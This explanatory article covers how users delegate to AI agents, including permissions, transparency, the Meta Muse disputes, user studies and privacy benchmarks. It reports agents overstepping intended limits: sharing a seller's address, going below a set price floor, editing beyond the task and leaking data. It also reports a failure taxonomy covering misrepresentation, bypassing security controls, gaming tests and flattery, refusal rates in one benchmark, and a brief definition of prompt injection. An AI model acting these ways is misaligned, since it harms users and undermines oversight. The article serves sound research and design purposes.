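# How users understand and control AI agents: context, permissions and explanations

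## What does a user hand over to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a user's goal over several steps by operating other software. It is built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. The agent connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, so that some of the text triggers actions such as changing a file, sending an email or making a card payment. The main kinds in use in 2026 are personal assistants (Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots), coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code) and agents that operate a browser.

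A user gives an AI agent access to data and some authority to act, then has to judge from a screen whether it is doing what they wanted. The agent's designers decide what it may see and do, when it stops to ask the user, and how it explains its work. Before language models existed, researchers were already studying whether people can understand and correct machines that act for them, and much of the vocabulary for this topic comes from research on control rooms, cockpits and office software.

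### The agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. It contains the user's request, general instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model reads the prompt and returns either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning a request to do something outside the model, such as reading a file.
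3. If the model returned a tool call, the software carries it out and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and responds again. The cycle ends when it returns a message instead of a tool call.

A model's context is everything it has to work from at a given step, and the user writes little of it. Before Codex adds the user's first message, it inserts a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions it finds in the user's configuration files, and the name of the folder it is working in. It then adds the result of every tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. When the context grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Part of that version is encrypted, so the user can't read that part to check whether an earlier instruction was kept.

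A chatbot that only answers goes through the cycle once, and its mistakes do no harm until somebody acts on them. An agent's mistake, such as a wrongly sent email, may take effect before anyone notices it. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, a September 2026 guide to personal agents, describes two other differences. An agent can start work on a schedule or a trigger, with nobody at the keyboard. It also keeps far more memory (information from earlier sessions that it can use later), which grows into a long-running profile of the user.

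### Booking a family trip

Suppose a parent asks a personal assistant to book a week in Lisbon for two adults and two children during the April school holidays, for no more than $5,000. To do the whole job, the agent needs roughly the following.

| What the parent hands over | What the booking needs from it | What else it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Dates when all four are free | Medical appointments, work meetings, when the house is empty |
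| Passport details | Names, numbers and expiry dates for the airline | Identity documents for the whole family, children included |
| Payment card | One payment for flights, one for the hotel | Any purchase up to the card's limit |
| Mailbox | Booking confirmations, a question to the hotel | Years of correspondence, and password-reset links for other accounts |
| Memory | Seat preferences, a child's nut allergy | A record of the family's habits that outlasts the trip |

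With that access, the agent can search, send email, pay and cancel bookings. Some mistakes are much more serious than others. A bad search wastes a few seconds. An email to the hotel is hard to take back once somebody has read it, and whether a payment can be refunded depends on the fare. Cancelling the wrong booking may mean buying the seats again at a higher price.

A request to book a trip may give a destination and a budget without saying whether the agent may move a dentist's appointment, accept a non-refundable fare or tell the hotel about an allergy. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that users often state the outcome they want much more explicitly than the authority they are giving the agent. A user may let an agent gather information and still expect to make the consequential decisions. In their example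 of a personal assistant, moving a routine appointment may be acceptable, but cancelling an important meeting may not. If the assistant never asks about such cases, it will eventually do something its user would have forbidden, but it stops being useful if it asks about every one.

The parent also hands over their name and reputation, and can be penalised for what the agent does. Resy, a US restaurant-booking service, banned a New York venture capitalist after his agent queried the site hundreds of times an hour looking for tables, according to a CNN report cited by Hindustan Times.

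In computer security, least privilege is the principle of giving a system only the access its task requires. For the trip, that could mean showing the agent when the family is free but not what their appointments are, and issuing a card number with a $5,000 cap. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a hotel's web page or an incoming email, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The loop makes this possible because tool results enter the same prompt as the user's request. Least privilege limits what an attacker can gain from prompt injection, but does not prevent the attack.

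### Four points of control

The parent can influence the booking before the agent starts work, when it proposes a plan, while it works, and after it finishes.

Users can set limits before the agent starts work. The parent can cap the spending, make the calendar read-only, or require a permission request (a message asking the user to allow or refuse one action) before any payment. In Codex, the opening prompt lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it must ask before running a command. The tool that runs those commands operates inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover outside tools the user connects, which have to enforce their own restrictions. A limit on one tool may therefore not apply to another that reaches the same data.

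A plan is easy to review and change because the agent hasn't acted on it yet. The parent sees a proposed flight, a hotel and an order of bookings, and can object to the 6 a.m. departure. Codex gives its model a dedicated tool for writing and updating a task plan. But a plan only predicts what the agent will do. If the flight sells out between the parent's approval and the payment, the next tool result will steer the agent towards an option the parent hasn't seen.

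While the agent works, the parent can watch the action trace, the on-screen record of the agent's steps, and interrupt. Codex supports this by passing along the model's output as it arrives. How much a person learns from watching depends on how many steps there are and how fast they go by. A permission request, by contrast, halts the agent until the person answers.

After the agent finishes, the user can review its closing message and whatever it has changed in the world. In Bolin's example, Codex reports that it has added a diagram to a document, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Review after the fact works well for that task because the user can see the whole result at a glance and ask for another version. But if the agent buys a non-refundable fare for the wrong date, the parent may lose the money even after spotting the mistake on the confirmation within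 seconds.

### Doing it oneself or delegating it

To have control at any of these moments, a person must be able to tell the machine what they want and see what it has done. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, describes two gaps between a person's goals and a machine's workings that make this difficult. The gulf of execution is the distance between a goal and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the machine's state and a judgement about whether the person has got what they wanted. Norman's refrigerator had both problems, because the controls labelled for the freezer and the fresh food interacted in ways the instructions did not explain, and the owner had to wait 24 hours to see what an adjustment had done.

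An agent greatly narrows the gulf of execution, because the parent can state the goal in a sentence, but it can also widen the gulf of evaluation. Someone who books a trip by hand learns along the way what is settled and what is not, while a parent who delegates has to work that out from a display. Adding more data to the display does not always help. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising but has a meter that shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate. Similarly, a parent who only wants to know whether the fare is refundable would have to work that out from a complete log of the agent's clicks.

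One response was to let users control objects directly. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts in quick, reversible steps and sees each result at once, as when dragging a file into a folder. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory instead built software that learned a user's interests and acted on them without being asked. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents their debates about the two approaches at two conferences.

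Shneiderman's central argument was that people take responsibility for results when they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the computer. He cited cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even when it could have helped. He also thought delegation wastes people's ability to spot patterns by eye. His group had plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by days until a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug in the program but turned out to be youths from one county, all brought in on the same day after drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that.

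Maes replied that the conditions which suited direct manipulation were disappearing. The web was vast, unstructured and always changing, most new users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. Her model was the travel agent, who buys a ticket knowing what the customer likes. She would also delegate some jobs however good the controls were. For example, she would not fix her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, was an early case of users setting limits beforehand. A user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months.

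By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes insisted that agents complement a good interface, that users must be able to bypass them, and that an agent is no use unless people can understand and control it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms as long as they ran beneath a predictable interface. But when asked about medical and cockpit systems, Maes said she had deliberately worked on problems where an error, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her reasons for delegating fully apply to the family trip, but her reassurance about errors no longer holds once the agent has a payment card, because its mistakes can cost the user money.

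### Supervising a machine that usually works

Users can delegate to different degrees. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels, from a person who does everything unaided to a computer that acts without regard to the person. Several levels in between are familiar from today's agents: the computer acts only if the person approves, acts unless the person objects in time, or acts first and reports afterwards. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the level of automation from the type of work, so one system can have a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information and a low level for choosing and acting. The parent might let the agent search for and compare flights freely, then choose and pay for one themselves.

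The work left to the person can be harder than it sounds. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch for failures and take over. She notes that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The main irony is that operators must check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Checking the trip is easier in some ways, because a parent can read an itinerary at leisure and needs no special training to see that the dates are wrong. But the parent would probably still find it hard to stay alert to a system that is nearly always right.

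Nobody can check everything an agent does, so people fall back on trust. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. People misuse automation when they rely on it beyond its abilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that could help, as paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Appropriate reliance on an agent means accepting its work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a design that simply increases trust could make people's reliance less appropriate. Trust can also be specific to a function. A parent could sensibly rely on the agent to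 find flights but not to read the cancellation terms.

### What an interface can reveal

An interface can help a person judge when to rely on an agent by showing its current state, its reasons, and what it will do next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a model along these lines, developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) treats the same division as three levels of transparency. For the trip, the current state might be "on the airline's payment page", a reason might be "chose the morning flight because the evening one breaks the budget", and the next step might be "will pay $1,900, then email the hotel".

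How much of this a person needs depends on how well they know the task. Li and colleagues argue that people doing a familiar task can infer an agent's intentions from its visible state alone, while people doing an unfamiliar one need to be told its reasoning or next steps. A consultant who flies the same route every month could follow a bare status line, but the parent, who has never booked four seats on a foreign airline, probably could not. Both would have to learn of a mistaken payment before it goes through in order to stop it, and a display of the current state may come too late.

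The three kinds of information also differ in where they come from. The agent's software can record the current state directly, such as which page is open or whether an email has been sent. The model generates the text that tells the user about reasons and intentions. Codex, for instance, receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary attached to an encrypted block. The loop itself does not guarantee that the summary covers everything that influenced a choice, or that the next tool call will match the intention shown on the screen.

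## What do users think their agents are doing?

In September 2026, the month Meta launched its personal assistant Muse in the United States, two users publicly accused it of doing things they had not allowed. One later learned that he had given it permission. Meta says the other must have done so too, but he denies it.

### Two disputes over Muse

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, Muse instantly told a buyer that the keyboard was still available, agreed on a price and gave him Robb's home address. Hours later the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale.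 The buyer, who had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, left after 20 minutes.

Robb first said that Muse had given out his address without permission, but he revised that claim after the Meta executive David Singleton got involved. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Muse had created a message template containing the pickup address, and Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Muse then sent the message to everyone who made an offer. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Robb told the Associated Press that he had expected the agent to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, regardless of which permission he had chosen. Muse also seems to have told a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error and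 declined to comment further.

The other user was Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine. While he was messaging his podcast co-host about new iPhones, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. Aten remembered refusing it access to his messages. When he asked Muse how it knew, it replied that it had picked up the text from notifications. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, he then found that Muse's message syncing was switched on and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database.

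According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Meta replied that Muse can't read messages until the user turns on both Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets a program open protected files, and Muse's own Messages connector. Singleton said that even a bug could not get around those steps, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong. Reece, an independent Mac developer, tested part of this in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026). He wrote code that tried to read the same database on his own machine, and macOS blocked it. When he tried through another program that had access, the system showed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read messages without permission, but he says it is very hard to reconstruct what happened on Aten's computer. Aten answered that even if he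 had unknowingly clicked something, a system should not surprise people this way.

What a user has authorised can differ from what they think they have authorised. Robb had authorised Muse to message any buyer, but he thought he had authorised it to prepare sales for him to confirm. If Meta is right about Aten, he turned on access in two separate places while believing he had refused it. If Aten is right, he granted no access and the fault is technical. The $100 discount was a different problem. Clearer permissions would not have prevented it, because Robb had stated the limit and Muse did not follow it.

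Meta's own description of Muse could lead a user to Robb's reading. *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), published after both disputes, says that before doing anything like sending an email or buying something, Muse shows the user what it is about to do and waits. Further down, it says that only purchases need approval every time, and that the user can let Muse do other tasks without asking. Someone who remembered only the first statement would expect what Robb expected. Muse also connects to Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically, without a separate decision by the user, if they are kept in the same Accounts Centre. Muse keeps a record of every permission the user has approved, but Robb would have had no reason to check it unless he already suspected a problem.

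### First-time users

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026; first released in 2025) studied 31 people using an agent for the first time, most of whom often used chatbots. Each person thought aloud while doing two 20-minute tasks with Manus or OpenAI's Operator, commercial agents that can control a browser. Each task was to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers deliberately chose easy tasks, and people mostly completed them. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent. The researchers still identified five barriers to using the agents.

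One problem was that the agents' behaviour did not match people's mental models, their working ideas of what a system does. Some participants typed only the first step of a task, intending to supply the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others worked hard on a long opening prompt because they feared that a poor one would set off a lot of unwanted work. When Operator asked one person to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides, they thought they had to make the slides themselves and said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

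Lack of trust was another barrier. Some participants would not hand over their account passwords, and one planning a trip lost confidence because the agent never asked whether they wanted one bed or two.

The agents also suited only users who were willing to state a goal and wait. Some participants wanted to shape each slide, and others asked for a pause button. When a request left out details, the agents made wrong assumptions about the user. One person asked for a slide deck about bats and got photographs with so little text that only someone who already knew the subject could have presented it. Another got travel advice suited to someone who had never flown. Both users discovered these assumptions only when they saw the finished work.

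Shome and colleagues also place error recovery under this barrier. Fourteen of the 31 participants had at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong. Those who did often blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves. A user who blames their own settings will try to change them, which does not help an agent stuck on a blocked page.

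The remaining two barriers concern communication and the agents' self-assessment. Users struggled to find important steps in the agents' dense logs and to put their preferences into words. Many wanted to choose flights themselves because they could not easily explain how they traded off stops, departure times and air miles. The agents also gave little sign of detecting when they were stuck or wrong. Operator got stuck in loops on slide-making websites it could not control, and Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

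The study had no comparison group and used agents from 2025, so it can't show how often people misunderstand Muse or Dots. But some participants rated an agent favourably even though it had failed to finish the task, which is a reason not to treat high satisfaction scores as evidence that users understand their agents.

### What software practitioners can see

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% claimed a partial understanding and 0.9% none. The interviewees were less sure, with almost half describing partial or no understanding. Interview and survey results can't be compared directly, but the researchers warn that people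 usually overestimate their understanding.

Practitioners mostly understand what they can inspect. In the survey, 73.9% manually review the agent's changes, 67.0% check its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% use another tool or a second agent to check the work. Interviewees were much less certain about how an agent decides what to do, when it will ask permission and where their data goes. One said there was no real way to perceive what sub-agents (agents the main one starts to handle parts of a job) were doing. Knowing how machine learning works did not necessarily help. Among survey respondents, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, and only 27.1% called agents transparent without qualification.

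Practitioners can't fully predict what an agent will do, so they decide what access to allow based mainly on how far an action can reach, how much harm it could do and whether it fits the task.

| Attitude to granting access | Condition or type of access | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
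| | Access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| | Trust in the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Request does not match the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator ("root") access | 56.1% |
| | Deletion of any kind | 23.4% |

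Most of these practitioners said they would never give an agent access to their email, which is one of the first things Muse requests. They probably had coding agents in mind, which seldom need email access, so the figure doesn't show that they would refuse it to a personal assistant. They also may not follow their stated principles at work, since 33.6% admitted they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

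Practitioners differ in when they supervise agents. Respondents could choose several answers, and 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts, 69.2% interrupt or redirect it while it works, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Some (40.2%) said they sometimes let the agent run with little monitoring.

Several interviewees had the same kind of surprise as Robb. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed other projects as well. Another granted full permission and found extra files and an edited README, the document that introduces a project. Both agents had stayed within their permissions but done more than the user meant. After a third interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues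 suggest that a user should be able to refuse either one action or a whole approach. A single "deny" button can't distinguish "you may not read my password file" from the broader "do nothing that requires my password".

When asked what they wanted, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting records or audit logs, 56.1% finer control over permissions, and 45.8% a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. The clearer view would have helped Aten most, since he had to search his own computer to learn that syncing was on.

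### Which failures do people expect to notice?

Interviews and usability sessions capture only a few kinds of surprise. To collect a wider range, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They counted as a failure any case where an agent handled a task in a way its user had not expected, but excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They drafted a list of categories from 120 posts, used a language model to search for missing ones, and then had a model label the whole collection. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the failures the model reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures. Across the whole collection, it found 6,623 instances of failure, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories in seven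 groups.

| Group | Share of instances | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress; uses far more resources than the task warrants; stops too early |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction; departs from the agreed plan; plans unwanted work; sticks to a plan that events have overtaken |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Gives a false account of its actions, its working environment, its tools or its sources |
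| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Works outside the task; takes a consequential step without asking; bypasses a security control; asks needlessly; exceeds its role; gives sub-agents too much work or power |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounds too certain; yields to the user against the evidence; flatters or apologises too much; overrates its own work |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses data to people or tools that should not have it |
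| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a test or hits a target without achieving the user's aim |

These shares reflect what people chose to post, mostly about coding. To learn which failures people had experienced, Mittal and colleagues recruited 73 experienced users, 45% of them software engineers. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one unprompted. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the categories, and every category was familiar to at least one person. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it.

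Participants also used five-point scales to rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they judged most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. People who found a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it about half a point less noticeable than people who had. They also rated it 0.60 points more serious and were less willing to delegate afterwards.

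Participants could report only the failures they had noticed, so this result doesn't show that experience makes people better at catching them. Anyone whose agent had bypassed a security control without their knowledge would have been counted as inexperienced. For the same reason, that only one of 14 raters reported an exposure of information could mean that such leaks are rare or that people seldom find out about them. Robb learned of his leak only after a stranger had been to his building.

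Participants who only imagined a failure more often proposed changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often reworded their instructions or checked the work more closely. Robb also began by changing his instructions. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes his message to Muse: "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." Such an instruction changes the model's input but does not necessarily withdraw a permission the user has already granted. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

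### Mascots and human manner

The Week's *Muse* reports that a new Muse user first sees Jolly, a fuzzy cartoon creature that waves, and then a request for access to their email and calendar. OpenAI's Dots resemble Muppets. Engadget argues that the cuteness distracts people from how much access the companies want, but adds that a cute avatar caused neither of the Muse disputes.

An agent's human manner could plausibly mislead users about how it will use a permission. A human assistant with standing permission to give buyers an address would probably still check that somebody was home. A user who thinks of an agent as a human assistant may expect the same common sense from it, and assume it will still check after they choose "allow always". Robb's expectation fits this account, but nothing he has said suggests that Jolly was the reason for it.

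Experiments on other kinds of machine link human features to trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features. In the other, how human a robot seemed was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed it. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, concludes that a humanlike manner raises engagement and trust but also encourages misplaced trust.

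Wording may matter more than appearance. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot that gave financial advice. Humanlike writing made the chatbot seem human more than any other feature did, a photograph of a person added a little, and a human name in place of a code number had no effect by itself. Even so, the differences between versions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed to people. If the same holds for personal agents, Muse's chatty apologies could shape users' assumptions more than Jolly does. But these experiments involved vehicles, robots and conversational systems, and they did not measure how much access people would give an agent or what they believed they had allowed it to do.

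## What should an agent be allowed to read and remember?

An agent that lacks a fact has to guess. Without the family's calendar, the agent booking the Lisbon trip might choose a week when one of the parents has to work, and without the note about a child's nut allergy, it has no reason to ask the hotel about breakfast. But an agent given access to everything may pass information to someone who should not have it, or let an irrelevant fact affect the task. For example, it might rule out every hotel on a hill because of an old email about a knee operation.

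*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that shared too much in a simulated workspace. The user asked it to check their to-do list and send someone called Nora a quick message with what remained. The agent sent her all 12 items. Goel and Gurevych judged that she should not have seen four of them, which concerned a plumber, a vet, a dry-cleaner and an outside business contact. But the user had not ticked anything off the list, so the agent had followed the request literally.

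### Contextual integrity

Whether that message was a mistake depends on who Nora is. A spouse may need to know about the vet, but a colleague waiting for a status update does not. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy based on differences like this. She argued that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it.

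A description of an information flow has five parts: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the conditions under which the information moves (such as in confidence or for one purpose only). Changing any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist treating the patient, but not to the patient's employer.

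On this view, a fixed list of sensitive data can't determine what an agent may share. An airline must have a traveler's passport number even though it is highly sensitive, while a vet's appointment doesn't belong in a work email, trivial as it is. The items in the trip example divide up as follows.

| Data | A flow that fits the booking | A flow of the same data that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The agent reads which dates are free | The agent tells the hotel that a medical appointment rules out Monday |
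| Passport details | The airline receives them to issue the tickets | A hotel-comparison site receives them, or the agent keeps them for later tasks |
| Payment card | The airline and the hotel each take one agreed payment | A website stores the card and charges it for an extra nobody asked for |
| Mailbox | The agent reads the booking confirmations | The agent explains a late arrival by quoting a parent's email to their manager |
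| Memory | The hotel kitchen learns of the nut allergy | The allergy turns up in a message to the other parent's colleagues |

The theory does not specify who decides the norms. People have had only a few years to work out what an agent may repeat, compared with centuries for doctors. Norms also differ between families, and Goel and Gurevych accept that their judgements about what Nora should see could vary between cultures, organisations and users.

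### Do agents share only what a task needs?

The Nora case comes from AgentCIBench, Goel and Gurevych's test of 15 agents. The benchmark fills a workspace with an invented user's messages, calendar, to-do list, shopping and other data. Each of its 117 scenarios contains an everyday request, a recipient, some items the agent's output must include and others it must leave out. The agent can see all of these items. No one is attacking the agent, so any leak results from its own behavior.

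On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half. Doing the task well did not prevent leaks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests. When it attempted the task, it leaked 32.4% of the time.

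These rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because the program that generated the scenarios searched for ones in which other models finished the task and leaked information. The differences between agents therefore mean more than the absolute numbers. The agents date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of them. But *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a later test of agents working over several steps, found a similar pattern. Most leaks happened on steps where the agent completed its task and shared more than the recipients were authorised to know. A parent who checks only that the hotel is booked would miss such a leak.

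When Goel and Gurevych told three of the models to name the recipient, and what that recipient may properly know, before writing anything, leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The models also included the required information in 86.3% of scenarios, up from 63.2%. A separate model that censored the finished drafts also reduced leaks, but it had no information about the task and removed so much that only 22.5% of the outputs still contained the required information.

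The alternative is to apply least privilege to data by filtering what the agent sees, since it cannot leak what it never receives. *Minim* (2026) describes a program on the user's own device that rates each element of a screen by how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then keeps, masks or removes it. The program let through about 12% of the elements and cut the exposure of irrelevant content by 89.9%. If the filter misjudges the task, however, the agent again has to guess at information it needs.

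### Asking at installation or during the task

Somebody still has to decide what data the task needs. Phone apps ask the user, either for all permissions at installation or for each one when the app first needs the data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach works well for agents.

Asking for permission at installation assumes that the developer knows in advance what the program will use, but an agent works that out during the task. When the parent sets it up, nobody can predict that an airline will later ask for a child's passport number, or that a hotel will offer a discount in exchange for an employer's name. The parent can only grant broad access and hope the agent doesn't misuse it, or grant too little for the agent to finish the task. People also easily forget permissions they gave at setup, which is how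 Meta explains the dispute over Jason Aten's messages. Wu and colleagues think installation is still a reasonable time for some decisions, such as signing in to an account the agent will use.

When an agent asks for permission during a task, the user can see why it needs the data. Phones can ask this way because a typical app needs only a few permissions. The family trip could need a name, a date of birth and a passport number for each of four people, plus a card, a phone number and a home address. Answering 15 separate questions would save a parent little or no effort compared with filling in the airline's form.

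### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues propose a third option, software that learns a user's choices and answers for them. To find out whether people's choices are regular enough to learn, they recruited 205 US adults online and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants imagined that they were training a futuristic personal assistant. They answered questions about their attitudes to privacy, picked the tools and data the assistant would need for several requests, then answered 20 questions about what it could share. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a one-time yes or no, after which the assistant would ask again.

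Five of the 20 questions were designed to include data the task did not need, and every question carried a warning that the agent or its tools might ask for too much. Still, 97.0% of participants granted unnecessary data at least once, and 91.1% withheld necessary data at least once. Nobody chose appropriately on every item.

Participants often overshared data that sounded harmless, such as the name of an online workspace, which they released needlessly in 88.9% of cases. They also mistakenly withheld data needed for a family booking, holding back a child's name in 65.1% of requests and passport information in 54.0%. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed the task required it, and about 38% of the time when they had judged it unnecessary. Requests for unnecessary data made some people more cautious. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once was 68.0%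 on the questions with only necessary data and 78.8% on those with unnecessary data, although there were only a third as many of those questions.

"Appropriate" here means that the tool needed the data, according to the researchers' list. Someone who won't give a child's name to a travel website may be making a choice rather than an error. An invented name would work in some situations, as Wu and colleagues note, but not for an airline ticket.

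The prediction model combines two methods. A language model uses the person's age group, education, attitudes and earlier decisions. Collaborative filtering, the technique shops use to recommend products, then adds what people with similar answers decided. The researchers tested the model on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants and withheld the answers it had to predict.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Share of requests it decided |
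|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by the user | 66.9% | All |
| Decisions on 1–4 earlier queries | 77.7% | All |
| Full history (4–16 queries) | 85.1% | All |
| Full history, high-confidence cases only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because the model left 74.1% of the requests for the user to decide. The first row is also weak. Participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so granting every request would have scored 69.3%, slightly better than the model did for a new user. But that rule would also have granted every request that participants had denied, whereas the model wrongly granted about 31% of them.

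With a full history, the model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had granted. Out of 100 requests in the same mix, it would release about five items the user didn't want to share and block about ten the user was willing to share. A wrong refusal may mean an extra question or a stalled booking, but the user can't take back a passport number once a website has it. The model did especially badly on payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused when the user would have agreed, so it would probably get the family through the flight search and then stop at the payment page.

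The model also did poorly on people whose choices depended heavily on context. One participant shared freely about travel and health but tended to refuse when the topic was finance or shopping, and the model was right about that person 49.0% of the time. Contextual integrity predicts that there are many such users.

The test left out every answer that came with "ask me next time", which made up about 55% of answers about necessary data. In these cases people had said they wanted to keep deciding for themselves, and the study does not show whether the model could recognise such cases. A good score on settled preferences therefore doesn't make the model safe to use when the user hasn't settled on one.

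A questionnaire at setup would be a poor substitute for a history of the user's decisions. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine recent language models could predict people's data-sharing answers from their demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes. The 1,000 people included Wu and colleagues' participants. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, which isn't comparable with the 66.9% above because the models had to match a point on a scale rather than a yes or no. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, since people who say they worry about privacy still share their data.

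### What assistants keep and when they use it

Permissions govern what an agent may read now, while memory determines what it can still use later. Typical systems keep two kinds of memory. One is a store of short facts, such as "daughter has a nut allergy", which the assistant writes down and uses in later sessions. The other is the history of past conversations, from which it can recall details.

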